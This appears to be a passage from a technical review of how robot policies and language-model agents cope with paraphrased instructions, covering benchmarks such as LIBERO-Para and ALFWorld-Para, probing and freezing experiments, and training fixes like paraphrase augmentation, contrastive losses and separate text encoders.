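Stray text can lower success even when it contains no numbers. On 100 Object variants, the fine-tuned SmolVLA succeeded in 62.3% of episodes with clean instructions, but in 11.3% when ordinary, irrelevant words padded the instructions back to their original length. On the unmodified Object suite, adding two such words lowered its success rate by 76.0 points and the other SmolVLA's by 31.8. With 32 words, both models' success rates fell almost to zero, while π0.5's fell by 16.4 points.

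Both SmolVLA models also lost more than 50 points on Goal when two irrelevant words followed the instruction, although both completed another task when given that task's instruction. A policy can therefore use its instructions and still be extremely sensitive to their wording. A policy can also be steady while hardly using its instructions, as OpenVLA-OFT is on Object.

### When a learned model judges success

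LIBERO's simulator checks the positions of objects, so rewording the instruction can't change how it scores a given result. Such a check is often unavailable on real robots, and some researchers use a vision-language model to judge progress from camera images and a description of the goal. Rewording that description may then change the model's judgment as well as the robot's behavior.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's progress score changes when the goal is reworded. Its benchmark, RoboRMBench, contains 2,390 recordings of real robots with known progress and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their goals. The paraphrases changed words, sentence structure, or whether the text described an action or its result. For identical robot behaviour, rewording the goal could substantially alter the score, and sometimes changed the judgement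 from failure to success or the reverse. In reinforcement learning, such a judge would break the condition R(s, a, g′) = R(s, a, g) and could teach a policy to act differently after a harmless rewording.

A reward model that gives steady scores isn't necessarily accurate either. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a test of Robometer, a learned reward model, on 3,584 recorded attempts to open one of two drawers. With the unrelated instruction "pick up the cup", nearly every attempt scored close to zero, so the scores did depend on the general task described in the text. But when the instruction named the other drawer, scores rose for attempts that had opened the drawer originally requested. Attempts that had opened the other drawer, which now matched the instruction, scored almost the same as before. A reward model like this could give a high score to a robot that opened the wrong drawer, and the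 score would hardly change if a paraphrase altered which drawer the user wanted.

### What a sound test must include

To separate understanding from indifference, researchers need to run the same policy from the same starting positions with several texts.

| Text given to the policy | Task to score | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training instruction | Original | Baseline success |
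| Paraphrase that keeps the object names | Original | Loss from new verbs and sentence structures |
| Paraphrase that replaces the object names | Original | Loss from unfamiliar names |
| Training instruction with irrelevant words added | Original | Sensitivity to extra text |
| Training instruction of another possible task | Original and requested | Instruction reliance, and whether the policy follows the new request |

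Li and colleagues combined paraphrases with a wrong instruction, and Ide and colleagues combined irrelevant words with a record of both tasks, but neither study covered every row. Each scene must allow several tasks that the policy has learned. Otherwise, the policy can pass without using the text. Reports should give results for each suite separately, because an average can combine a suite with 2% reliance and one with 100%.

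Several people should check the paraphrases while looking at the scene, since equivalence depends on which objects are present. Researchers should also save the exact string that reaches the policy, which would have exposed the stray settings in LIBERO-Plus. They should keep the number of movements between camera updates the same in every condition. If a learned model judges success, it should receive one fixed, checked description of the goal, so that rewording the policy's instruction can't change the judgment.

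The number of tasks matters as well as the number of episodes. With 500 paired episodes, Li and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 2.6 points on a fixed set of tasks. They found that OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on Goal, with a 95% interval of 6.8 to 14.4 points when they treated the ten tasks as fixed and 3.6 to 20.0 points when they treated them as a sample. Running more episodes of the same ten tasks would not remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling so few tasks.

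## Does training on a task erase word meanings or leave them unused?

A network may be pretrained on many examples of both "stove" and "cooktop" and still fail on "cooktop" after training on a task. There are two main explanations. Task training may change the network until it no longer represents the two words as related, which text-game researchers call semantic degeneration. Or the network may still represent them as related while the policy relies on other features, because nothing in training required it to use the relation.

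The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Test | If training erased the meanings | If the policy leaves them unused |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary questions before and after task training | Scores fall | Scores stay about the same |
| Freezing the pretrained part during task training | Paraphrases cause fewer failures | Paraphrases still cause failures |
| Removing the traces of new wording from a paraphrase's internal vector | Little improvement, because the meaning is gone | Much improvement |

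Researchers also have to rule out a third possibility, that the model never learned the synonym in the first place.

### Household agents and their vocabulary

ALFWorld-Para provides the most direct test. Kim and colleagues wrote 29 paraphrases of each of 226 household goals and gave them to agents built on two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. They compared four reinforcement learning algorithms. The first, PPO, also trained the grid-world agent described earlier. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, GiGPO also compares individual steps, and StraTA has the model write a strategy before its first action. For comparison, they also prompted several language models to do the tasks without reinforcement learning on them.

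The last two columns of the table separate paraphrases that reword only the request from those that replace the objects' names with synonyms.

| Agent | Original goals | All paraphrases | Relative loss | Names kept | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 7B | 86.0% | 49.8% | 42.1% | 73.5% | 10.6% |
| GRPO, 7B | 75.8% | 50.9% | 32.8% | 68.4% | 19.7% |
| GiGPO, 7B | 95.8% | 61.8% | 35.5% | 89.2% | 12.1% |
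| StraTA, 7B | 92.1% | 62.5% | 32.1% | 89.6% | 15.0% |
| PPO, 1.5B | 56.5% | 27.1% | 52.0% | 45.7% | 2.9% |
| GRPO, 1.5B | 73.4% | 46.7% | 36.4% | 68.6% | 14.7% |
| GiGPO, 1.5B | 84.4% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 78.3% | 18.2% |
| StraTA, 1.5B | 91.6% | 53.2% | 41.9% | 84.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 54.0% | 29.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 82.1% | 60.1% | 26.8% | 77.5% | 31.7% |
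| Mistral Small 3 (24B), prompted | 80.7% | 63.8% | 20.9% | 76.5% | 44.2% |

Relative losses ranged from 21% to 52% across all models tested. GiGPO-7B led the prompted Qwen3-14B by 13.7 points on the original goals but by only 1.7 points on the paraphrases.

Most of the loss comes from synonyms. Ten of the 29 types replace the names of both the object and its destination, as when "put a book in sidetable" becomes "put a novel in the end table". For GiGPO-7B, these ten types account for about 85% of the total loss.

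Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have created this weakness. Replacing the goals' names with synonyms lowers GiGPO-7B's success rate by 86%, and it lowers that of the same 7B model, prompted without training, by 87%. The second figure is less certain because the prompted model's success rate is low, but training evidently improved how the agent plays without improving how it handles synonyms.

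To test for erasure, Kim and colleagues gave the models one of the benchmark's 111 replacement names at a time, along with all 82 of ALFWorld's object labels, and asked which label the name referred to. Random guessing would be right 1.2% of the time. The 7B models chose correctly in nearly 80% of cases and the 1.5B models in about half, and reinforcement learning hardly changed either figure. The names that 7B models missed under all five phrasings of the question were mostly rare ones, such as "range eye" for a stove burner and "bath tissue spindle" for a toilet paper holder. The trained models missed largely the same names as the untrained one.

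### Seeing the book and leaving it on the table

Kim and colleagues then examined what agents did when the object they needed was in view. Their "taken rate" is the share of steps at which the agent takes the target, counting only steps where the target is visible and the agent has not yet taken it. The trained agents' taken rates were above 90% under the original names but between 20% and 56% under synonyms, where some of the trained 7B agents scored below the untrained model's 41.3%.

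An agent that sees a book at five steps and picks it up at the fifth has succeeded, but its taken rate is only 20%. A rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that the agent left four out of five targets behind, because hesitation also lowers the rate. The rate covers only the object to pick up, although the agent must recognise the destination under its new name too.

Missing vocabulary could still explain some of the failures, because each goal contains two names. If the probability that a 7B model has learned a given name is 0.8, it has learned both names in about 64% of goals. GiGPO-7B succeeds in 89% of episodes with the original names, so it would succeed in about 57% with synonyms, far more than its actual 12%. For the 1.5B models, the probability is 0.5 per name, or 25% for both, which would reduce GiGPO's success from 78% to about 20%, close to its actual 18%. The calculation is rough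 because it treats all names as equally common and assumes that a name the model hasn't learned always causes failure. But it suggests that some small agents fail mainly because they never learned the synonyms, while the larger ones fail for another reason.

Kim and colleagues attribute the larger agents' failures to binding. The vocabulary question lists every label in the game, but a playing agent discovers labels gradually. If the goal says "novel" and the agent has found only "book 3", an object labeled "novel" could still be in a closed drawer. During training, the word in the goal always matched a label in the room, so an agent could earn full reward by searching until it found that word. An agent that follows this rule walks past the book, even though the model can identify a novel as a book when asked.

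This account explains the results well, but the results don't show whether the agent is allowing for unseen objects or has only learned to match strings. A second benchmark suggests that closed containers aren't the whole problem. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, observations list everything in the current room, including the contents of containers. Synonyms still lowered the average score of four trained 7B agents from 50.9 to 29.9 out of 100, although the agents faced some uncertainty because they couldn't see other rooms. The trained agents scored 69.8% to 73.5% on vocabulary, compared with 71.2% for the untrained model.

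The rest of the agent's abilities appear intact. When a separate program, BINDIntent, replaced each synonym with a matching label from the room, the trained agents' success on synonyms in ALFWorld-Para rose by between 17.5 and 49.1 points without any change to their weights.

### Editing a robot policy's internal vectors

Many robot policies lose the ability to produce sensible text, so they can't easily answer vocabulary questions. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang instead examined the policies' predicted movements and internal vectors on LIBERO's Goal suite.

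They gave each policy the same camera image with a paraphrase and, separately, with each of the ten training instructions. They then checked whether the movement predicted for the paraphrase was closest to the one predicted for the correct task's training instruction. Random movements would pass 10% of the time.

| Policy | Closest to the correct task | Success, training wording | Success, handwritten paraphrases |
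|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 96% | 90% |

Some information about the task therefore survives a paraphrase in all three policies. However, the movement closest to the right one can still be too inaccurate to complete the task. SmolVLA passed this test about half the time but completed only 7% of the tasks. The comparison uses the first camera image of an episode, and a small error there can send the arm along a quite different path later. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that most failed attempts on LIBERO-Para ended far from the successful path.

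Yin and Zhang then changed the vectors inside VLA-Adapter. In this policy, the pretrained model Qwen processes the instruction and camera image, and a separate network of 24 blocks turns its output into movements. They ran a task with its training instruction and again with a paraphrase, under identical conditions. In the second run, just before the last of the 24 blocks, they replaced Qwen's output with the output from the first run. This removed 96.8% of the difference between the predicted movements and raised success from 60% to 96%. When they inserted the vector of a different task, the predicted movement shifted towards that task.

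The experiment locates the cause of failure in the vector that reaches the last block. Yin and Zhang also write that it proves the correct task information survives the language part of the network. The experiment alone can't show this, because the replacement vector comes from a run with the training instruction and already contains the correct information. Replacing the vector would have raised success just as much if Qwen had lost the paraphrase's meaning completely.

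A later test avoids this problem by removing information without adding any. Using eight of the ten tasks, Yin and Zhang found 32 directions in which Qwen's outputs for paraphrases consistently differed from its outputs for training instructions. They removed those directions from the outputs for the other two tasks, and repeated the procedure until every task had been among the two. If u₁, …, u₃₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing them from a vector z gives

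z′ = z − Σᵢ (uᵢ · z) uᵢ.

The relative difference between the movements for the paraphrase and the training instruction fell by nearly half, from 0.4361 to 0.2282. Removing 32 random directions left it nearly unchanged, at 0.4386. Successes rose from 11 to 18 out of 20 episodes.

This is much better evidence that the policy leaves usable information unused. The directions came from other tasks, so removing them couldn't add information about which task to do. The rest of the paraphrase's vector must already have identified the task, and the wording had been interfering.

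Replacing the camera view that Qwen received with a fixed dummy image also raised success on LIBERO-Para, from 46.8% to 61.6%, while the rest of the policy still received real images. A dummy image adds no information about word meanings, so missing word knowledge can't have caused all of the original failures.

These experiments have two limits. First, Yin and Zhang's handwritten paraphrases mostly keep the objects' names, as in "switch the stove on" and "lay the bowl down onto the plate". If the 32 directions came from such sentences, they may reflect new verbs and word order more than synonyms for objects, which caused the largest losses on LIBERO-Para. Second, VLA-Adapter is unusual in passing so much of its task information through a single place. Replacing the vectors at the best single layer removed only 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5. No policy met all three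 criteria that the researchers had set before the analysis for a breaking point common to all architectures.

### What happens when the pretrained part stays frozen

If fine-tuning erased word meanings, freezing the pretrained vision-language part should protect them. In LIBERO-Para, Kim and colleagues compared the ordinary π0.5, with the whole network trained on LIBERO, to a version with only the action expert trained. Both used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps. Yin and Zhang also trained a π0.5 with a frozen vision-language part, but they took that part from a policy that had already learned LIBERO and trained a new action expert from random weights.

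| Version of π0.5 | Training wording | LIBERO-Para | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything fine-tuned | 97.6% | 71.4% | 73% |
| Vision-language part frozen before LIBERO training | 78.6% | 39.1% | 50% |
| Vision-language part adapted to LIBERO, then frozen | 93.0% | 73.6% | 79% |

Freezing the vision-language part before LIBERO training made the policy worse with the training wording and much worse with paraphrases. This version failed close to the successful path in 12.5% of episodes, compared with 2.4% for the ordinary π0.5, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the frozen part sometimes identified the task but the action expert carried it out clumsily. That can't explain the whole difference, because even if all those near misses had succeeded, the frozen version would have succeeded in only 51.6% of episodes.

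When paraphrases kept the object names, the frozen version lost 29 points and the ordinary one only 9. Replacing the names as well lowered the frozen version's score by another 20 points and the ordinary one's by 32, but the relative losses were similar (40% and 37%). Freezing therefore gave almost no protection against new object names, and it made the policy much worse at handling new verbs and sentence forms.

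The comparison is still an imperfect test of whether training erases word meanings. π0.5 had already been through large-scale robot training, so the part that was frozen was no longer an untouched language model. Freezing also prevented that part from adapting to LIBERO's simulated camera images, and a policy that can't recognise the cabinet in those images will fail however well it represents the word.

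Yin and Zhang's version supports this reading because it kept most of its success with a vision-language part that had adapted to LIBERO before they froze it. But the two experiments differ in other ways, such as the amount of training and whether the action expert started from random weights, so the adaptation may not explain the whole 34.5-point difference.

SmolVLA is a clearer case against erasure. Its language layers stay frozen during training, so training can't have removed word meanings from them. Yet it completed 72% of the Goal tasks with the training wording and only 4.5% with LIBERO-Para's paraphrases.

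The common advice to freeze the encoder therefore needs qualifying. It came from work on agents whose pretrained encoder handled only text, such as the Zork I player with frozen RoBERTa. In a VLA, the pretrained part also processes images and may have to adapt to them. Freezing can preserve the relation between "stove" and "cooktop", but it doesn't make the rest of the policy use that relation.

### Evidence that robot training damages language

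Fine-tuning seems to cause some damage. π0.5 started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model that correctly answers 53.8% of the questions on VQAv2, a test about photographs. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found that π0.5 answered 8.2% correctly. Its captions had shrunk to fragments such as "Kitchen pan", and it correctly answered none of the questions about where things were in a robot's surroundings.

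To repair the damage, they combined the weights of the two models. For each layer, they took the difference between π0.5's weights and PaliGemma's and split it into components, ordered by size:

W = W_PaliGemma + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Here σₖ is the size of component k, and the vectors uₖ and vₖ give its direction. The merged layer equals PaliGemma's when every αₖ is 0 and π0.5's when every αₖ is 1. The researchers kept both models' weights fixed and trained only αₖ, using image captions and robot movements. The merged model scored 48.7% on VQAv2 and still completed 88% to 93% of the tasks in three LIBERO suites.

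A model can therefore learn to control the robot without losing its language ability. But the repair doesn't show that this ability had survived in π0.5, because Aissi and colleagues put PaliGemma's own weights back in. They tested only captions, questions and ordinary robot tasks, so it's unclear whether the merged policy would follow "switch on the hot plate" any better.

A policy may also lose the ability to answer questions without losing the relations between words. π0.5 produces almost no useful text, yet it is among the more robust policies on LIBERO-Para. It may have lost mainly the ability to turn its internal vectors into sentences, which it doesn't need to move an arm.

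Two other studies differ on how much policies gain when training preserves language. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) compares training on robot actions alone with training that also includes general questions about images. The policy with mixed training stayed within 1.5 points of the original model on image-and-text tests and succeeded in 69.4% of trials when moved from tidy training scenes to randomised ones. The policy trained only on actions could no longer produce valid text and succeeded in 10.7%. But the mixed data may have helped in ways unrelated to word meanings, and the test changed the scenes, not the instructions.

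*LangForce* describes a less successful attempt, in which researchers also trained the policy to predict the instruction from the camera image. The policy still wrote fluently in response to text, but it often answered unrelated questions with robot commands, and its control of the robot improved only a little. The researchers conclude that preserving general language ability isn't enough unless the words affect which action the policy chooses.

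### Words that reach the policy but don't decide its actions

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested more directly whether information inside a policy affects its behaviour. In scenes from LIBERO's Object suite, they changed the instruction to name a different visible object. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the requested object from the internal vectors of four policies. The probes were highly accurate, but the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

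A probe can succeed without the policy encoding what the words mean, because the object's name is in the input and the network may just pass it along. The experiment also used new targets instead of synonyms, but it does show that a policy can contain the information it needs and still act against it.

When Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names in the Goal suite's instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded in 81.5% of episodes, compared with 98.0% for the original instructions and 11.7% for unrelated sentences. The model could achieve much of this success without using the nouns. For example, only one of the ten instructions begins with "push", and only one with "turn on". The words around the nouns are enough to identify five of the tasks, and guessing among the tasks that fit each remaining instruction would raise the average success rate to 70%.

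This result is hard to reconcile with LIBERO-Para, where new object names did the most harm. The difference may arise because a synonym such as "container" can refer to the wrong object on the table, while a random noun usually refers to nothing there. Consistent with this, the researchers found that nouns for objects outside the scene changed the predicted movements less than the names of other visible objects did.

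Fine-tuning also changed how the policies arranged their internal vectors, which tended to group by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards. Probes could still identify the object, so that information had not disappeared, but it had become less prominent in the representation.

### How both explanations can be true

The linear network of Kumar and colleagues, described earlier, shows how partial erasure and poor use can occur together. Fine-tuning moved the feature values of two synonymous instructions apart, to √2 for the training instruction and 1 for its paraphrase. Suppose that another task has the value 0. A probe that divides the tasks at 0.5 would still assign the paraphrase to the right task, and the paraphrase would also pass a vocabulary test based on the same values. But the policy's output depends on the exact value, so it is still wrong for the paraphrase.

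How much each process contributes probably depends on the agent. The household agents are language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they receive all their input as text, and their vocabulary scores hardly changed in training, so there is little reason to think that training erased the synonyms. VLA-Adapter has a language model of only half a billion parameters and is designed to alter it as little as possible, so much erasure was unlikely. π0.5 has had far more robot training and has clearly lost language abilities, but its performance drops comparatively little on paraphrases.

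It also matters whether the agent must match the reworded term to text or to an image. A household agent that reads "novel" must connect it to a written label, "book 3", which it might do by comparing words. A robot must connect "cooktop" to an area of a camera image, which requires a link between the word and what a stove looks like. A policy could keep the relation between "cooktop" and "stove" but lose the link to the image, or the reverse. Freezing the language layers, as SmolVLA does, protects only the relation between words.

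## What changes to training make a policy robust to rewording?

A policy that learns each task from one sentence can rely on any feature that distinguishes those sentences. The most direct fix is to train it on several sentences per task. Researchers have also added a loss that favours similar internal vectors for equivalent texts, passed the instruction to a separate encoder, and mixed general language data into robot training.

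### New labels for old demonstrations

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*, started with 80,000 demonstrations in which people steered a robot in an office kitchen, following only 551 fixed commands. A recording of the robot picking up a can may also show how to pick up the leftmost can or the red one, so their method, DIAL, looks for further true descriptions of each recording.

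Crowd workers first described 2,800 of the recordings. The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that gives matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP then compared the first and last frame of every recording with 18,719 candidate instructions, some written by the crowd workers and some by GPT-3. In the best version of the method, a candidate became a new label for a recording only if CLIP assigned that candidate a probability of at least 0.2.

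Training with the extra labels raised the real robot's success rate on 60 new instructions from 42.5% to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from spatial instructions such as "knock down the right soda". On rephrased instructions, such as "lift the yellow rectangle", success rose only from 60.0% to 66.7%, which seems to be one more success in 15 trials.

Labels made without looking at the recording lowered overall success, to 27.5% with synonyms swapped in from a fixed list and to 30.0% when GPT-3 rewrote whole instructions. Adding more labels didn't help either. Success was 35.0% with ten labels per recording, 57% of which human raters judged accurate. Even in the best version, only 68.8% of the new labels were accurate, so a policy can evidently tolerate some wrong ones.

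### Paraphrase training with a control

DIAL's labels added new information as well as new wording. Li and colleagues isolated the effect of wording by training OpenVLA further on its own demonstrations from LIBERO's Spatial suite and changing only the instructions. A language model wrote 21 paraphrases for each of the ten tasks, and each training sample was paired with one of them. A control policy received the same amount of further training with the original instructions, because extra training alone might change how a policy responds to paraphrases.

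Both policies used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and here they meet in a dimension of 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.)

| Policy | Training instruction | Paraphrases from the training pool | Withheld paraphrases | Another task's instruction |
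|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Further training on paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |
| Further training on original instructions | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | not reported |

Compared with each policy's own score on the training instruction, a paraphrase lowered success by 38.0 points before the further training and by 32.0 for the control, but raised it by 2.0 after paraphrase training. In a second training run, the paraphrase-trained policy lost 2.0 points and its control lost 36.8. The policy had not simply memorised 210 strings, because it did equally well on withheld paraphrases in a more conversational style. Typing errors and odd capitals, which it had never trained on, lowered its success by only 6.8 points, down from 28.8. Hill and colleagues had found the reverse effect, that training with typo noise helped their agent with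 synonyms.

Before the further training, OpenVLA predicted the demonstrated movements far better with the original training instruction than with a paraphrase. Its loss was 0.0002 with the original and 2.68 with the paraphrase. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 99.98% with the original and about 7% with the paraphrase.

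The method also worked on the Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. There the loss from a paraphrase shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0 for OpenVLA, and from 10.4 to zero for OpenVLA-OFT. The controls still lost 43.6 and 10.0 points. Further training lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success with the training instructions by about 3 points, but the control's fell by nearly as much, so the paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop.

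Instruction reliance stayed at 97% on Spatial and 100% on Goal, so the policies had not become robust by ignoring language. But they may have become too tolerant of wording differences that change the task. One author had judged that some of the test paraphrases did change it. A policy that follows those paraphrases should fail the original test more often, yet the paraphrase-trained policy lost only 1.9 points on them, compared with 40.2 for the control. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the policy overlooked real differences or the author judged Spatial's descriptions too strictly. The training paraphrases came from the same language model as the test paraphrases and passed the same automatic check, so some of them probably described a slightly different task too.

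### Words that the paraphrases leave out

Paraphrase training helped much less for the version of π0 that Watts and Cui tested. They estimate that it improved success on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms, or about four percentage points at the rates they report. The word "purple" alone could still change the policy's success on a task by 61 percentage points.

The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Li and colleagues averaged over many paraphrases of ten tasks for which the policy had demonstrations. Watts and Cui searched for the largest differences between single wordings, and 12 of their 20 tasks involved a noun absent from the training text. Training on rephrased instructions about a carrot gives a policy no practice with a new noun such as "keyboard".

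Training on paraphrases can also fail to make a policy robust on familiar tasks if the paraphrases all share some feature of the wording. In the earlier linear example, the policy's output was a·m + b·w, where m stood for meaning and w for a quirk of the wording. Adding a training paraphrase without the quirk (m = 1, w = 0) forces b to zero, so the output depends only on meaning. Now suppose a third feature, v, marks the word "stove", and every training instruction contains that word. The output becomes a·m + b·w + c·v, and gradient descent from zero ends at a = c = ½ and b = 0. An instruction that says "cooktop" instead (m = 1, w = 0, v = 0) gets an output of ½, still half the correct value.

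This may well apply to the OpenVLA experiment. The prompt for the paraphrases required them to keep every object, and the published examples keep the words "bowl", "plate" and "ramekin". The withheld paraphrases followed the same rule. The near-complete recovery is therefore good evidence of robustness to new verbs and sentence structures, but little evidence of robustness to new object names, which cause the largest losses on LIBERO-Para.

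A study with Greek instructions better shows what happens when the training and test instructions come from different sources. Kirouane, Giaples and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies*, trained policies on English and machine-written Greek instructions for the Goal suite, then tested them on Greek instructions from a different language model. Five of the ten new instructions used a different content word. For "stove", for instance, the training text used a word that also means "kitchen", while the new text used the everyday word for a hob ring.

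When policies were trained on one Greek phrasing per task, switching to instructions from a different writer lowered their success by 30.8, 24.8 and 14.4 points in three runs. With seven phrasings per task, the drops were 12.4, 11.2 and 13.4 points, about half as large on average. Training on the extra phrasings also lowered success in English by 3.6 points. Greek success with the training wording varied by more than 30 points between runs, so the researchers compare each run only with itself. One of the new instructions also mistakenly uses a word for "wine store" instead of "rack", so the policies could not have avoided all of the loss.

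The policies that trained on one Greek phrasing had also trained on only one English phrasing per task. Yet when the researchers replaced nouns in seven of the ten English instructions with synonyms, such as "hob" for "stove", success fell by only 4.7 points on average. The pretrained model's proficiency in a language can evidently matter as much as the number of phrasings in the robot data.

### A loss that pulls equivalent texts together

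Paraphrase training rewards the right action and leaves the network free to represent each wording as it likes. Because training on four prompt layouts had not brought a language model's vectors for the same situation closer together, *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* adds a contrastive loss that acts on the vectors directly:

C(i, j) = E[ max( Δ(zᵢ, zⱼ) − Δ(zᵢ, zᵢ′) + 1, 0 ) ]

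Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the network's vectors for the same situation (an observation and a goal) in layouts i and j, and zᵢ′ is its vector for a different situation in layout i. Δ is the squared distance between two vectors, and E is the average over situations the agent meets during training.

If the matching pair has a squared distance of 4 and the non-matching pair has a squared distance of 0.5, the loss is 4 − 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. Training can lower the loss by moving the matching pair together or the non-matching pair apart. The loss reaches zero once the matching pair's squared distance is smaller by at least 1. Giving every text the same vector would leave a loss of 1, so the network can't reach zero loss by ignoring its input.

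The complete objective adds this term to the PPO loss:

L = L_PPO + (α/n²) Σᵢⱼ C(i, j)

The sum covers all pairs of the n = 4 layouts, and the new term has weight α = 0.5. The agent collects rewards only in the first layout and uses the other three only to compare vectors.

In the household game, the average similarity between layouts rose from 0.376 to 0.806 for the smallest model. All three models succeeded more often on a fifth layout that no agent had been trained on.

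| Model | PPO on four layouts | PPO on one layout with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 66% | 76% |

The loss also seems to have improved what the model learned about the household tasks. The model answered 63.2% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly, compared with 50.2% after ordinary training on four layouts.

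Results in the grid world were less convincing. The larger Flan-T5 averaged 82% success over the four layouts with the contrastive loss and 85% with ordinary training on all four. GPT-Neo's success still dropped when the layout was ordinary prose. The fifth layout changed headings and order but kept the object names, so these experiments don't show whether the loss would help with synonyms.

Li and colleagues tried a related penalty on a robot policy. The penalty grew with the difference between the policy's action probabilities under the training instruction and under a paraphrase. Success on paraphrases was 81.6% with the penalty and 83.6% with paraphrase training alone, a difference within the noise. Paraphrase training had already removed almost all of the drop in success from rewording, which left the penalty little to improve. The penalty also acted on the policy's output rather than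 its internal vectors, and ordinary training already trains the output toward the same action for both texts.

### A separate encoder for the instruction

Both methods need equivalent texts to train on, but *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes an architecture change that does not. Its diagnostic interventions suggested that a policy becomes more sensitive to wording when it encodes the instruction together with the camera image. Grounded Semantic Re-binding (GSR) therefore uses a frozen T5 encoder to process the instruction alone.

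In the GSR version of VLA-Adapter, the pretrained model Qwen still processes the image, but its text input is always "perform the task". A small trainable layer converts T5's vectors to the action network's input size. The action network starts from random weights and learns from the ten training instructions of the Goal suite, without any paraphrases.

| Policy | Version | Training wording | LIBERO-Para |
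|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Original | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | T5 added, original instruction input kept | 97.0% | 47.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | GSR | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| SmolVLA | Original | 72.0% | 4.5% |
| SmolVLA | T5 added, original instruction input kept | 76.0% | 13.5% |
| SmolVLA | GSR | 78.0% | 49.1% |
| π0.5 | New action expert, no T5 | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | GSR | 91.0% | 75.6% |
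| π0.5 | GSR, trained twice as long | 96.0% | 75.8% |

The version of VLA-Adapter that received the instruction through both T5 and Qwen failed because the policy hardly used T5. When Yin and Zhang gave T5 the wrong instruction and Qwen the right one, success fell only from 47.3% to 44.0%. When Qwen got the wrong one, success fell to 5.1%. Either input was enough to identify the task in training, so they had to remove the instruction from Qwen to make the policy use T5.

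The whole action network also has to learn the new input. In a check of 100 episodes, retraining only its last block gave 34% success on paraphrases, retraining the last four blocks gave 49%, and retraining the whole network gave 75%. Adding trainable parameters without T5 brought no gain, so the improvement didn't come from a larger network.

SmolVLA needed a different design. Sending T5's vectors straight to the action part gave only 13.5%, which Yin and Zhang attribute to the words not interacting with the image. The successful version puts the vectors in the positions that SmolVLA's own language input used to occupy, so that its later layers can combine them with the image. But this version also replaced the original instruction with the fixed sentence, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

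π0.5 gained only two points, from a single training run. Its own language input already handled paraphrases fairly well, so the researchers kept it and used T5 as a supplement. The policy barely depended on the supplement, since a wrong instruction in T5 lowered success by only 1.6 points. GSR therefore helps most where the original language input is weak, and it still leaves VLA-Adapter 27 points below its score with the training wording.

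Yin and Zhang also built ParaVLA, a policy without a joint vision-language model. T5 encodes the instruction once per task, the image model DINOv2 encodes the camera pictures, and only the action network combines the two. Excluding T5, ParaVLA uses 0.33 billion parameters at each step, about a tenth of π0.5's size. It completed 92% of episodes with the training wording and 91% with ten handwritten paraphrases, which Yin and Zhang describe as near-perfect robustness. However, those paraphrases mostly keep the objects' names, and ParaVLA scored 72.5% on LIBERO-Para, close to π0.5's score.

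ParaVLA's robustness to rewording depended heavily on its text encoder. When the language part of SmolVLA's pretrained model replaced T5, the success rate was still 85% with the training wording but only 41% with the handwritten paraphrases. A larger image model didn't bring the gains that vision-language models usually show with size, so it is unclear whether the design would suit a robot that has to learn hundreds of tasks.

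### Mixing language data into robot training

If robot training damages a model's language ability, developers could keep training it on captions and questions alongside the robot data, which is called co-training. Yin and Zhang credit π0.5's good results on paraphrases to its large and varied training mixture, but they did not compare it with a version trained without that mixture.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared Magma, a policy co-trained on vision-language data, with two versions of π0. One version had extensive robot pretraining before fine-tuning on the Bridge dataset. The other started from the pretrained vision-language model and learned robot control from Bridge alone. The table gives the share of episodes in which the gripper came close to the correct object at any point.

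| Instruction | Magma, co-trained | π0, robot pretraining and Bridge | π0, Bridge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| New verb | 90.6% | 88.9% | 99.3% |
| Negation added, about an irrelevant object | 79.2% | 71.9% | 79.9% |
| Object described by its appearance | 91.7% | 95.5% | 99.0% |

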